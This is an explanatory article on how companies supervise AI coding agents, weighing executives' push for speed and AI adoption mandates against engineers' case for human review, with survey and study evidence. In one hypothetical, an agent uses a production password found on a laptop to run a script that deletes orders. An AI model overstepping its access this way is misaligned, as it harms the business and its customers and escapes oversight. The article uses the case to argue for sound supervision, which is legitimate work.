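# Human oversight versus speed in enterprise deployment of agentic AI and coding assistants

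## What coding agents do and where people check them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, running commands and editing files itself. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used one at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used one daily. Employers have been slower to adopt them. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about two in ten organizations were scaling coding agents, including 31% of those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

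People at many companies that use these agents disagree about how closely to supervise them. Many executives argue that agents produce software faster than people can, and that a rival who uses them fully will ship first. They see a person who must approve every step as the slowest part of the process, and think it costs less to rely on automated tests and repair what breaks. Many of the engineers responsible for the results reply that somebody has to understand a change before it reaches customers, because somebody will have to repair it at night when it fails. They expect the time saved on review to be lost later to outages and code that nobody on the staff can maintain. Some people in each role take the other side.

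### One bug, fixed two ways

Suppose an online shop's checkout applies a discount twice when a customer enters a discount code and then changes the delivery address. A programmer picks up the bug report. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of the current code and every past version. She works on a branch, a separate version of the code where her changes affect nobody else.

She might use a coding assistant, an AI tool that suggests code as a person writes but leaves each step to them. She finds the file that computes the total and starts typing a correction, and the assistant suggests the rest of the line. She accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. Then she runs the tests, small programs that run the checkout on sample baskets and compare its totals with the correct ones, and writes a new test for the double discount.

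Next she opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase. GitHub hosts the repository in this example, and its *About pull requests* describes a page that gathers the discussion, the history of the change, the results of automated checks and the "diff", which shows the lines that differ from the old version. In code review, someone other than the author reads the diff and either asks for corrections or approves the change. The software can enforce this review with a merge gate, a rule that keeps the merge button disabled until certain conditions are met. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists approval by another collaborator and passing the required tests as common conditions.

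Merging adds the change to the main version of the code. Deployment puts that version onto the machines that serve customers, called production. Some firms deploy automatically after a merge, while others have a person start the deployment. Anyone with production access, meaning passwords or keys that work on the live system, can also change that system directly, without a pull request, merge or deployment.

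With a coding agent, the same programmer describes the fault in two sentences and asks for a fix. The agent searches the repository, reads the checkout files, and runs the shop's code to reproduce the error. It edits two files, runs the tests, edits again after one fails, and opens a pull request. Along the way it issues shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do things like list a folder or erase a disk. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after merging, describes the developer's part in such work as orchestration in place of manual coding. The pull request follows the same path to production as before, but it now comes after a long series of steps taken by the agent instead of the programmer.

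### Approving actions and reviewing code

A person can intervene while the agent works or after it has finished. Intervening during the work takes the form of action approval, in which a person permits a single action the agent asks to take, such as running a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which, according to the company, it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when asking was still the default, says that a user who has to answer frequent requests cannot start a large task and walk away. Auto mode removes most of the requests by having a classifier, a second AI model, decide whether an action may run. In current versions it is the default for interactive sessions, so a programmer who wants to approve actions herself generally has to choose to.

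Agents that run on a provider's servers rely more on restrictions than on asking a person for approval. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can access only the repository it is working in; it makes its changes on a branch, and a person decides whether to take them further. When the agent adds code to a pull request, a person must still, by default, click to run the repository's automated workflows, which may hold passwords and other secrets. Administrators can turn off this requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or access to those secrets.

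Code review comes last, and its rules also differ slightly for agents. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the programmer who gave Copilot the task can approve the resulting pull request, but her approval does not count toward the number required to merge, so a second reviewer has to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count an AI reviewer's approval toward that number.

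Either check can succeed while the other fails. Suppose the agent needs realistic orders to reproduce the double discount, and it finds a password for the production database in a file on the programmer's laptop. It uses the password to run a clean-up script, which deletes last week's orders. Then it submits a correct fix for the discount, and the reviewer rightly approves it. The diff doesn't show the deletion, which someone could have prevented only by stopping the command.

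Suppose instead that every action is harmless: the agent reads files, edits copies on the programmer's own branch and runs tests. She could inspect each request carefully and find no reason to refuse any of them. But the fix cancels the discount for addresses abroad, and no test covers that case, so only the reviewer can catch the mistake.

People who review generated code carefully are not reliably careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. In a sample of this size, that difference could be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs did look harder at several of the riskiest requests, including destructive commands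 and changes to production settings. Those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less closely, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did, which could help a firm trace a problem afterwards.

The 61% figure covers seven types of action that differ widely in danger. 36% of respondents often approved access to the internet or outside tools without careful review, but 21% did so for reading secrets and other sensitive files. The figure is also a weak estimate for the whole profession, because the answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited largely through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, and the team discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect. The comparison between the two habits is more reliable,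 because each respondent answered for both.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for degrees of supervision appeared in the debate over autonomous weapons before people applied them to coding agents. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command, weapons that act under an operator who can override them, and weapons that act without human input. For software, a human in the loop approves each step, and a human on the loop watches the work and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the agent works without approval or monitoring.

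The same task can combine these positions. If the programmer lets the agent run in auto mode and follows its progress on screen, she is on the loop for its actions, while the colleague who must approve the merge is in the loop for its code. If she goes to lunch, she is out of the loop for the actions, although no setting has changed. Human Rights Watch (2013) likewise classed some weapons that technically had a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited.

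Software engineers have since given "on the loop" another meaning. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) uses it for people who design the agent's "harness", meaning the specifications, quality checks and guidance that shape its work. Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that people who insist on inspecting every line become a bottleneck, since agents generate code faster than anyone can read it. A person in the loop would repair the faulty checkout code, while a person on the loop in Morris's sense would change the harness, perhaps by adding a test that no basket receives the same discount twice. The change helps with every later fix to the checkout, but a person or another program still has to watch for a command that is deleting orders now.

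### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how it could spread through a review system built from several agents. In its hypothetical example, one agent links a pull request to the wrong bug report in a confident, detailed description, and the pull request's author approves the description without reading it. Later agents then summarize the change based on the wrong bug and send it to reviewers with the wrong expertise. In a survey of 116 people who program with AI, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that only 25.0% thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. It also found that 99.1% had at some time accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug, but this is weaker evidence of automation bias, since most programmers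 could probably say the same about their colleagues' code.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, predates coding agents by forty years. It describes industrial plants where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch for faults and take over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

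Bainbridge also argued that skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may be a novice again when the alarm sounds. She suspected that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned under manual control. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more than ordinary skill. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, only whether the results look acceptable. Together, these points mean that the more reliable the machine, the less able its supervisor is to catch the rare error. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation*, a review of several fields, found that technology had become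 faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Not all of this applies to software. The half-hour limit applies to someone watching a quiet display, whereas a reviewer can leave a pull request until morning and read it twice. Requests for action approval, however, interrupt users all day and are nearly all harmless, which creates a risk of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many repeated requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual requests. Bainbridge's point about skill applies most directly, since a programmer who has not written checkout code for a year is less able to judge a diff. Unlike the operators of many plants, a software team can often withdraw a bad deployment within minutes, although it can recover deleted orders only if someone kept a copy.

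A reliable agent under a bored supervisor can do less harm than a clumsy one under close watch. In an invented example, one in 20 of the clumsy agent's actions is dangerous and its supervisor stops 80% of those, so one action in 100 does damage. If one in 2,000 of the reliable agent's actions is dangerous and its supervisor stops only 10% of those, about one action in 2,200 does damage. The reliable agent is then some 22 times safer per action. That advantage disappears if it takes 22 times as many actions, or if the firm, reassured by its good record, gives it access that makes each remaining mistake 22 times as damaging. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system a single mistake can damage. In the case of the deleted orders, the blast radius depended on one password in a file on a laptop.

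## Adoption mandates and the executives' case for speed

Some programmers use AI tools because their employers require it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, published an internal memo that staff had received late the previous month, Fortune reported. He wrote that he was publishing it because someone was already leaking it. Lütke had earlier invited staff to experiment with AI, and he now called that invitation "too much of a suggestion". The memo set rules for everyone at the company, including Lütke. Shopify would treat "reflexive" use of AI as "a baseline expectation" and ask about it in performance and peer reviews. A team that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

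Coinbase, the largest US-based cryptocurrency exchange, went further. It had bought licenses for two AI coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that employees told the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, that getting half the engineers to use them would take up to six months. Armstrong instead posted a message telling every engineer to sign up by the end of the week. They did not have to use the tools daily until they had some training, but anyone who missed the deadline would have to explain why at a meeting on Saturday. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) recounts that some had a good reason, such as just getting back from a trip. Armstrong fired those who did not. When he told the story in August 2025, he did not say how many he had fired, but he spoke of "a couple of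 people" who had not signed up, so the number was probably small.

In 2026 attention moved from whether people used AI to how much they used it. AI companies measure and bill use in units of text called tokens, so a token count shows roughly how much work someone hands to AI. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" from the usage data of more than 85,000 colleagues. It listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", according to Gergely Orosz in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Microsoft had introduced a similar board in January. Amazon's board, Kirorank, scored activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform.

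Unlike Coinbase's deadline, these boards were not orders from the top. Amazon later called Kirorank a beta dashboard that had never been a formal or approved tool, as Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Salesforce came closer to a quota. Its engineers had a desktop widget that showed their spending beside the minimum the company expected, which in one week of spring 2026 was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor.

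### The argument for pushing

Executives who push employees to use AI rely on some mix of four claims: people don't change their working habits unprompted, skill with AI comes from using it, competitors are already adopting it, and delay causes losses that don't appear in incident reports.

Lütke and Armstrong both cited their own companies as evidence about habits. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, spoke more generally, telling Roytburg (2026) in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Distrust is part of the reason. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites a survey by DORA, a research program on software teams, in which about 30% of developers said they trust AI output "a little" or "not at all".

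But some of those developers distrust AI because they have tried it on their own code. The research firm Forrester, in *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI*, advised companies to be "judicious, not reflexive". Even the engineer who leads AI enablement at Coinbase, introduced only as Kyle, said that no company could tell every engineer to use AI all the time. He was speaking in October 2025 on the programming podcast Syntax, in *Is Coinbase Really Writing Half Their Code With AI?*

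An executive can answer that an engineer's refusal to use a tool is informative only if the engineer has tried it. Coinbase's order required little more than trying the tool, which makes it easier to defend than a spending target, although dismissal is a harsh penalty for not opening an account. By October nearly all of Coinbase's engineers were using Cursor, according to Kyle. Many would probably have adopted it without the order, since he also described colleagues rushing to try each new integration. The case for compulsion has weakened since then, because nearly all the developers JetBrains surveyed in 2026 already use coding agents.

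Lütke wrote that people learn to use AI well by "using it a lot", and that many give up after one disappointing prompt. His argument is plausible, but it leaves out the skills that people stop practicing, which was Bainbridge's worry.

At Shopify, Lütke asked colleagues to give each other feedback and to share failures as well as successes. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, checks what the heaviest users are building. He told Gergely Orosz that he learns more from seeing whose tokens are the most expensive than from seeing who uses the most. These practices are a reasonable way to spread skill with the tools, but they don't improve employees' ability to read code, which would need separate time.

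The claim about rivals is the most urgent. Lütke compared Shopify to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which one has to keep running to stay in the same place. If the company grows by 20–40% a year, he argued, each employee must improve at least that fast to keep up. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Armstrong said he had seen engineers ship in days what used to take a team weeks, and that this influenced his decision to lay off 14% of Coinbase's staff. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Velocity Labs, a team at Amazon's cloud business, took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

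Most companies have not had results like these. *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* (Gross, 2026) cites a McKinsey report of September 2026 in which only a quarter of companies said that agentic tools had meaningfully accelerated their product development. In 30% of the companies, productivity fell after teams began using the tools. Some of the loudest advocates, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, are also heavily invested in the technology they urge on their employees, as Roytburg points out.

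Averages may not reassure an executive, because a company loses customers to its fastest competitor. If one rival in four has really sped up, the other three have reason to worry. Yet the same figures suggest that buying the tools and rushing people onto them does not explain why a quarter gained and 30% lost. Martin Harrysson, a senior partner at McKinsey, argues that companies have to reorganize around small teams that supervise agents. The threat from rivals is therefore a better reason to learn to use agents well than to set a deadline.

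Delay costs money, but the loss is hard to see. When a checkout goes down, somebody writes a report with a date, a duration and a loss. If a feature worth $50,000 a week waits four weeks for a reviewer, the company loses $200,000 and nobody writes a report. A manager who judges review only by the incidents it prevents will miss this loss, and so will tend to require too much review. Lütke's line that "stagnation is slow-motion failure" describes a loss of this kind.

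Haste, too, does harm that goes unrecorded, such as the hours colleagues lose repairing work its author never read. Moving too fast can also do more damage than moving too slowly. A late feature loses a few weeks of income, while a faulty payment system can send out money that the company never recovers. The sensible response is to spend reviewers' time where a mistake would be expensive and find quicker checks for the rest.

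Even if all four claims are true, a company could still have a person read every line. The case for using AI more supports checking it less only if review is what slows delivery and the mistakes it catches are easy to fix. Sometimes both conditions hold, but neither follows from Lütke's memo or Armstrong's deadline.

### Systems that move money

Armstrong did not take that step for the part of his business where mistakes do the most damage. He brought up "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write software and using the result without reading it closely, in the same podcast interview in which he described the firings. The podcast, Cheeky Pint, is hosted by John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong on bitcoin going to $1 million* covers the AI mandate for about three minutes, starting an hour and 12 minutes in, according to the episode's running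 order.

Most of the coverage was about the firings, but Sandmark's *Coinbase Fired Engineers Who Wouldn't Use AI* (2025) also quotes Armstrong on limits: "You don't want people vibe-coding these systems moving money". He said Coinbase had encouraged people to review such code, and that it needed appropriate checks "with humans in the loop". He also said the company was still working out the best way to run a codebase written by AI.

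He repeated the point in a September 3 post on X, which CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO reveals 40% of the company's code is AI generated* quotes. He wrote that AI had written about 40% of Coinbase's code, that this code had to be "reviewed and understood", and that some areas of the business could not use it at all.

Kyle's account a month later is broadly consistent with this. He said that AI never makes the final decision at Coinbase and that all code goes through the same review, whether an engineer or an agent produced it. He guessed that some 60% of the AI-written code was in TypeScript, which the company uses mainly for the customer-facing parts of its products. These are traditionally less sensitive than the systems behind them. Engineers on those core systems used AI too, but had to keep quality high. Both men had an interest in reassuring customers, and neither said how closely reviewers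 were reading the code. Kyle did say that although an engineer could now produce three pull requests a day, reviewing three was "just as painful as ever".

The executive with the harshest mandate of 2025 kept human review and distinguished high-stakes work from low-stakes work, which is much of what engineers ask for. His mandate gave reviewers more code to check.

### When use becomes the target

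The token leaderboards of 2026 measured only usage. Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely Orosz estimates that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps $100 million or more after the discounts Meta presumably gets. The average across 85,000 people was about 700 million tokens each, or $10,600 at list price.

Some of the spending on tokens may have been worthwhile. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. "It's like, this is easy money," he told *Forbes*. "Keep doing it. No limit." But engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that many developers ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. One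 long-serving engineer suspected that the waste didn't matter, because the records of that use could help train Meta's next coding model.

Fear partly drove up measured AI use at Microsoft. A fairly new engineer there admitted to inflating his numbers so that nobody would think he "uses too little AI". He asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, and got the answers ten times more slowly. He had it prototype features he never meant to build, then discarded the prototypes. He used the agent by default even when he knew he could work faster by hand. Salesforce engineers looked up what their colleagues were spending and aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

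Amazon employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the Kirorank leaderboard. The company had told them token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees told the *Financial Times* they thought managers were watching the counts anyway.

This is a textbook case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before anyone tracked token counts, a high count was probably a sign that an engineer had found something useful to do with AI, because most heavy users had. Once the count could affect someone's reputation or job, raising it was easier than finding a use for AI, so counts rose and no longer showed who had found one. Software managers had earlier had the same problem with lines of code, which programmers could increase by writing longer programs.

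Measuring engineers by token use undervalues code review. Suppose one engineer spends a morning reading a colleague's change to the checkout and finds that it cancels discounts for addresses abroad, while another has an agent build a prototype that nobody wants. The second uses millions of tokens and the first may use none. Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, argues in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) that tokens are easy to generate but take people a lot of work to review, so the metric rewards whoever produces the output and leaves the burden with the reviewer. Conaway thinks developers with an incentive to maximize output will probably become more willing to accept poor code without rigorous review.

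The evidence that this happens is suggestive at best. One Meta developer blamed some serious incidents on careless AI-generated code, and thought a colleague behind one of them had cared more about volume than quality. BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 962 American desk workers in 2026 about "workslop", polished-looking AI output that somebody else has to fix. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work*, 52.7% admitted sending some, and sending it was more common among people whose employers encouraged AI use. The 38% who had received it said they spent an average of 3.4 hours a month revising it.

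Those workers were not all programmers, though, and encouragement may simply increase AI use and so produce more of both its good and bad results. A better test would compare how long reviewers spent on each change before and after a company began ranking people by tokens. A token target could even lead to more review at first, because an engineer can use many tokens by asking an agent to review code, but it would not give her a reason to read the code herself. Amazon has counted reviews as well as code changes, but in a count of reviews, a glance counts as much as an hour's reading.

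### The retreat from counting

Meta's leaderboard was gone by the day after *The Information* published numbers from it in April 2026. Amazon scrapped Kirorank in May, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president at Microsoft, wrote in an email that tokenmaxxing, the usual name for running up one's token count, was "not what we are optimizing for". Uber's chief technology officer said his company had also moved on.

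Amazon revised its guidelines for the role of software engineer on October 27. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the accompanying memo to staff, explains that senior engineers debated how much the guidelines should say about AI. They decided to concentrate on results for customers, the business and the team, because any definition of good AI practice would probably look outdated within a year. The memo describes token counts, adoption rates and counts of code changes as "deeply flawed" measures. In sharp contrast to Coinbase's Saturday meeting, it tells engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools to treat that as "a finding, not a failing", document the reasons and take them to a manager.

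This is only a partial retreat, however. Terkowitz also told engineers that AI would be central to good practice, whatever form that took, and that anyone who had not started using it should do so as soon as possible. He wrote that the flawed measures correlate well with the results that matter, and he expected this to continue for some time. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that managers should look at the tenth of users with the lowest adoption to learn what is stopping them, and at the highest tenth to see whether delivery has risen to match. The company also has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

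The correlation may well be real but misleading, because strong teams may adopt new tools sooner and would have delivered more anyway. It could also weaken once people know that managers are looking at both ends of the distribution. Checking the heaviest users against what they deliver is a sensible precaution, and it resembles what Thawar was already doing at Shopify. Shopify had renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day, until they confirm the jump was deliberate.

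Much of this retreat was about money. Uber found that maximizing token use raised its costs without necessarily making developers more productive, and one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to set limits. Executives can cut such waste without giving reviewers more time. Jain's proposed replacements, which would get closer to the engineers' concern, include how often AI-assisted changes cause failures, how much human time each change takes to review, and whether a team can verify changes as fast as it produces them.

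### How far executives and engineers disagree

The clearest test would ask executives and engineers at the same companies the same questions, but the available figures do not allow that comparison. In the AI Impact Report 2026 from LeadDev, a publisher and conference organizer for engineering leaders, 58% of respondents said their organization measured the impact of AI by token use. In the same report, 57% called this ineffective for gauging real value, and only 19% rated tokenmaxxing as effective. If both questions went to everyone, at least 15% of respondents work at organizations that use a measure they consider ineffective. These figures combine all respondents, so they do not show whether the people who chose the measure are the ones who defend it.

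Some executives have publicly complained about AI-generated work, while some employees have embraced the tools. By September 2026 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that employees pass on unread, leaving colleagues to sort them out. Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of Duolingo, announced in 2025 that his company would go "AI-first", but said in May 2026 that he had got carried away. He said that 20% of a thousand AI-written stories for language learners might be "pure slop". Some of Microsoft's most senior engineers were in the top five on its leaderboard of AI token use, and an employee built the equivalent leaderboard at Meta.

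These are public statements by prominent people, who may not be typical, and chief executives have reasons to sound careful. Still, few of them argue that nobody should check the code, and few engineers in these accounts want to give up the tools. Executives and engineers disagree more about who bears the burden of checking it. An executive who asks for more output sees it within weeks, while the reviewer gets a longer queue. A new hire worried about his job may decide it is safer to be seen using AI than to work slowly.

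## The engineers' case for reviewing what agents write

Most developers like AI tools, but few trust the output without checking it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses, and 62% of those who answered the question viewed AI tools favorably. 48.0% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Developers also tend to keep AI away from live systems. According to the company's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 67% use AI to generate code in areas they already know, and 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

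Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also announced that 87% of developers have some trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025. Much of that increase probably comes from a change in the question. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The 2026 total includes people who trust the output only when they can check it.

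Checking AI-generated code is getting harder. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for its AI Code Review Report 2026, which Kerner (2026) describes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, 67% said pull requests had become larger, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the report and benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't keep up.

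### Mistakes in tidy code

Reviewers often judge how closely to read a change by how it looks. Clumsy names and leftover fragments suggest a hurried author. An agent's wrong code tends to be as neatly laid out and confidently commented as its right code, and LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) warns that this polish makes bugs harder to spot. The checkout fix that cancels discounts for addresses abroad might arrive as a well-named function with a clear explanation, giving a reviewer no reason to slow down.

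That makes agents' mistakes harder to see, but not necessarily more common. Some of the figures on how common they are come from companies that sell AI review. CodeRabbit's *2025 was the year of AI speed* said AI code had 1.7 times as many issues and bugs as human code, a number LeadDev repeated in April 2026. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* reports 1.6 times as many review findings per pull request, based on 22,743 AI-written pull requests, and presents this as 1.6 times as many bugs. But a finding is only a reviewer's suggestion, and developers acted on just a third of those Kodus tracked. Large pull requests also collect more findings than small ones, whoever wrote them.

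Academic comparisons have found smaller differences. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people in public GitHub repositories, and checked whether anyone reverted, or undid, the merged changes within 90 days. Maintainers reverted 11.5% of the human changes. The rate for agents ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin, and the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human changes or slightly less often, and most of the differences were not significant. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that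 developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones, but reverted those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often.

These results weaken the claim that agents simply write worse code. They don't show that the code would be safe without review, because people had accepted the merged changes and had also chosen which tasks to give the agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that those tasks were mostly repetitive and well structured. The results also don't show that review kept the failures down. Kraishan's data contain review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, against 51.2% of Copilot's, yet maintainers reverted Codex's about half as often. Reviewers may have looked harder at the more troublesome changes.

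Results may be worse inside companies. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani cites Faros AI data from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI adoption, they merged considerably more work, but code churn, a measure of how much code gets rewritten, rose 861%. Kraishan, by contrast, found that none of the five agents' code needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than people's. The Faros figure compares whole teams, so the increase may partly come from teams writing more code.

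Defenders of speed reply that human code has bugs too, and the maintainers of two long-running open-source storage projects agree. *Using LLM for code review in storaged* (2026) describes their code, which goes as far back as 2008. Many people have reviewed it, and the maintainers check it with tests and automated analysis, but users still report bugs "somewhat regularly".

This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from agents, but a poor reason to review their code less than a colleague's. If agents make mistakes at the same rate as people, a team that merges 25% more changes will ship 25% more mistakes, with the same number of people to find and fix them.

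Automated tests can take some of that load. They run the same way on every change, and 11% of LeadDev's respondents said they were mostly checking that AI-generated code runs and passes its tests, which can be automated. But a test catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for. If an agent misunderstands the discount rule and writes both the fix and the test, the test may repeat the misunderstanding and pass. A reviewer is most useful for comparing the change with what the shop wanted. That takes someone who knows the discount rules, and preferably a description of the intended behavior that the agent did not write.

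### Code that nobody on the team understands

Review is also one of the ways a team learns how its software works. In LeadDev's survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how much a change could break and how it would affect the wider design. A firm can therefore require human approval of every change and still have nobody who could fix a faulty one quickly.

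InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) similarly reports survey findings that agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells tools for tracing failures to their cause and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A survey is also weak evidence that AI-generated code raises failure rates, because a team that ships more changes will see more failures even if the rate stays the same.

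An experiment gives better evidence on comprehension. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students from two US colleges 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the files directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, which left the student to write or adapt the code. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, using only the chatbot.

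Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. They then did worse on most of the questions about what they had submitted:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in it | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Pick their own snippet from two that do the same thing | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63.0% | 86.0% |
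| Predict what a given change would do | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Students could have picked out their own snippet about 50% of the time by guessing, so the agent group barely recognized its code. Reviewers don't need to remember code, though, because they can look it up. The group's weaker answers about what the snippet was for are more worrying, because the students had it in front of them. But they were just as good as the chatbot group at predicting the effect of a change, which is also part of a reviewer's job.

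The agent group lost most of its advantage once it no longer had the agent. It scored about four percentage points higher on the added features, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.712). The researchers' statistical model suggests that starting from better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, while understanding that code less lowered it by about 20.

Reading the agent's edits may have helped. The seven students who accepted edits file by file at least once averaged 77.7% on the questions, compared with 61.5% for the six who at least once accepted pending edits by sending the next prompt. But the students who accepted edits file by file had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge, and their average was still below the chatbot group's. Review may therefore preserve some of the understanding that comes from writing code, but probably not all of it.

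The students spent at most an afternoon on a small website, using a model that newer ones far surpass. Better agents would probably produce a better first version, but that alone wouldn't help anyone understand it. It is also fair to ask why an engineer should need to work without an agent. One student saw little use in the chatbot's lessons, asking "What's the point of learning all this" when the AI could build it.

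Agents can also explain code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public repositories. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code or behavior, ahead of requests for new code. A team may not need to remember every detail if it can recover the details when needed.

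This works well for routine changes. It is riskier during an outage, when an engineer has minutes to decide whether the agent's explanation is right, and perhaps whether to let the agent alter a live database. The engineer needs to know the system well enough to notice a wrong answer. For the parts of a system where a wrong repair could lose money or data, it makes sense for at least two people to understand the code before anything breaks. Elsewhere, a clear description of each change and a quick way to undo it may be enough.

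### Who answers for a failure

An agent can't explain an outage to a customer or work the night shift when the checkout fails, so the engineers who have to do both want someone to read its changes first. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, argues that the author of a change should supply evidence that it works, through automated tests and manual checks, and that teams should use review for risk, intent and accountability. Without that evidence, he writes, the author is "just moving work downstream".

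When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and only 14% chose the person who approved it. If the engineer who made the request has several agents running and a manager watching her output, holding her accountable settles whom to blame but doesn't give her time to read the code. Engineers who raise accountability are often asking for that time.

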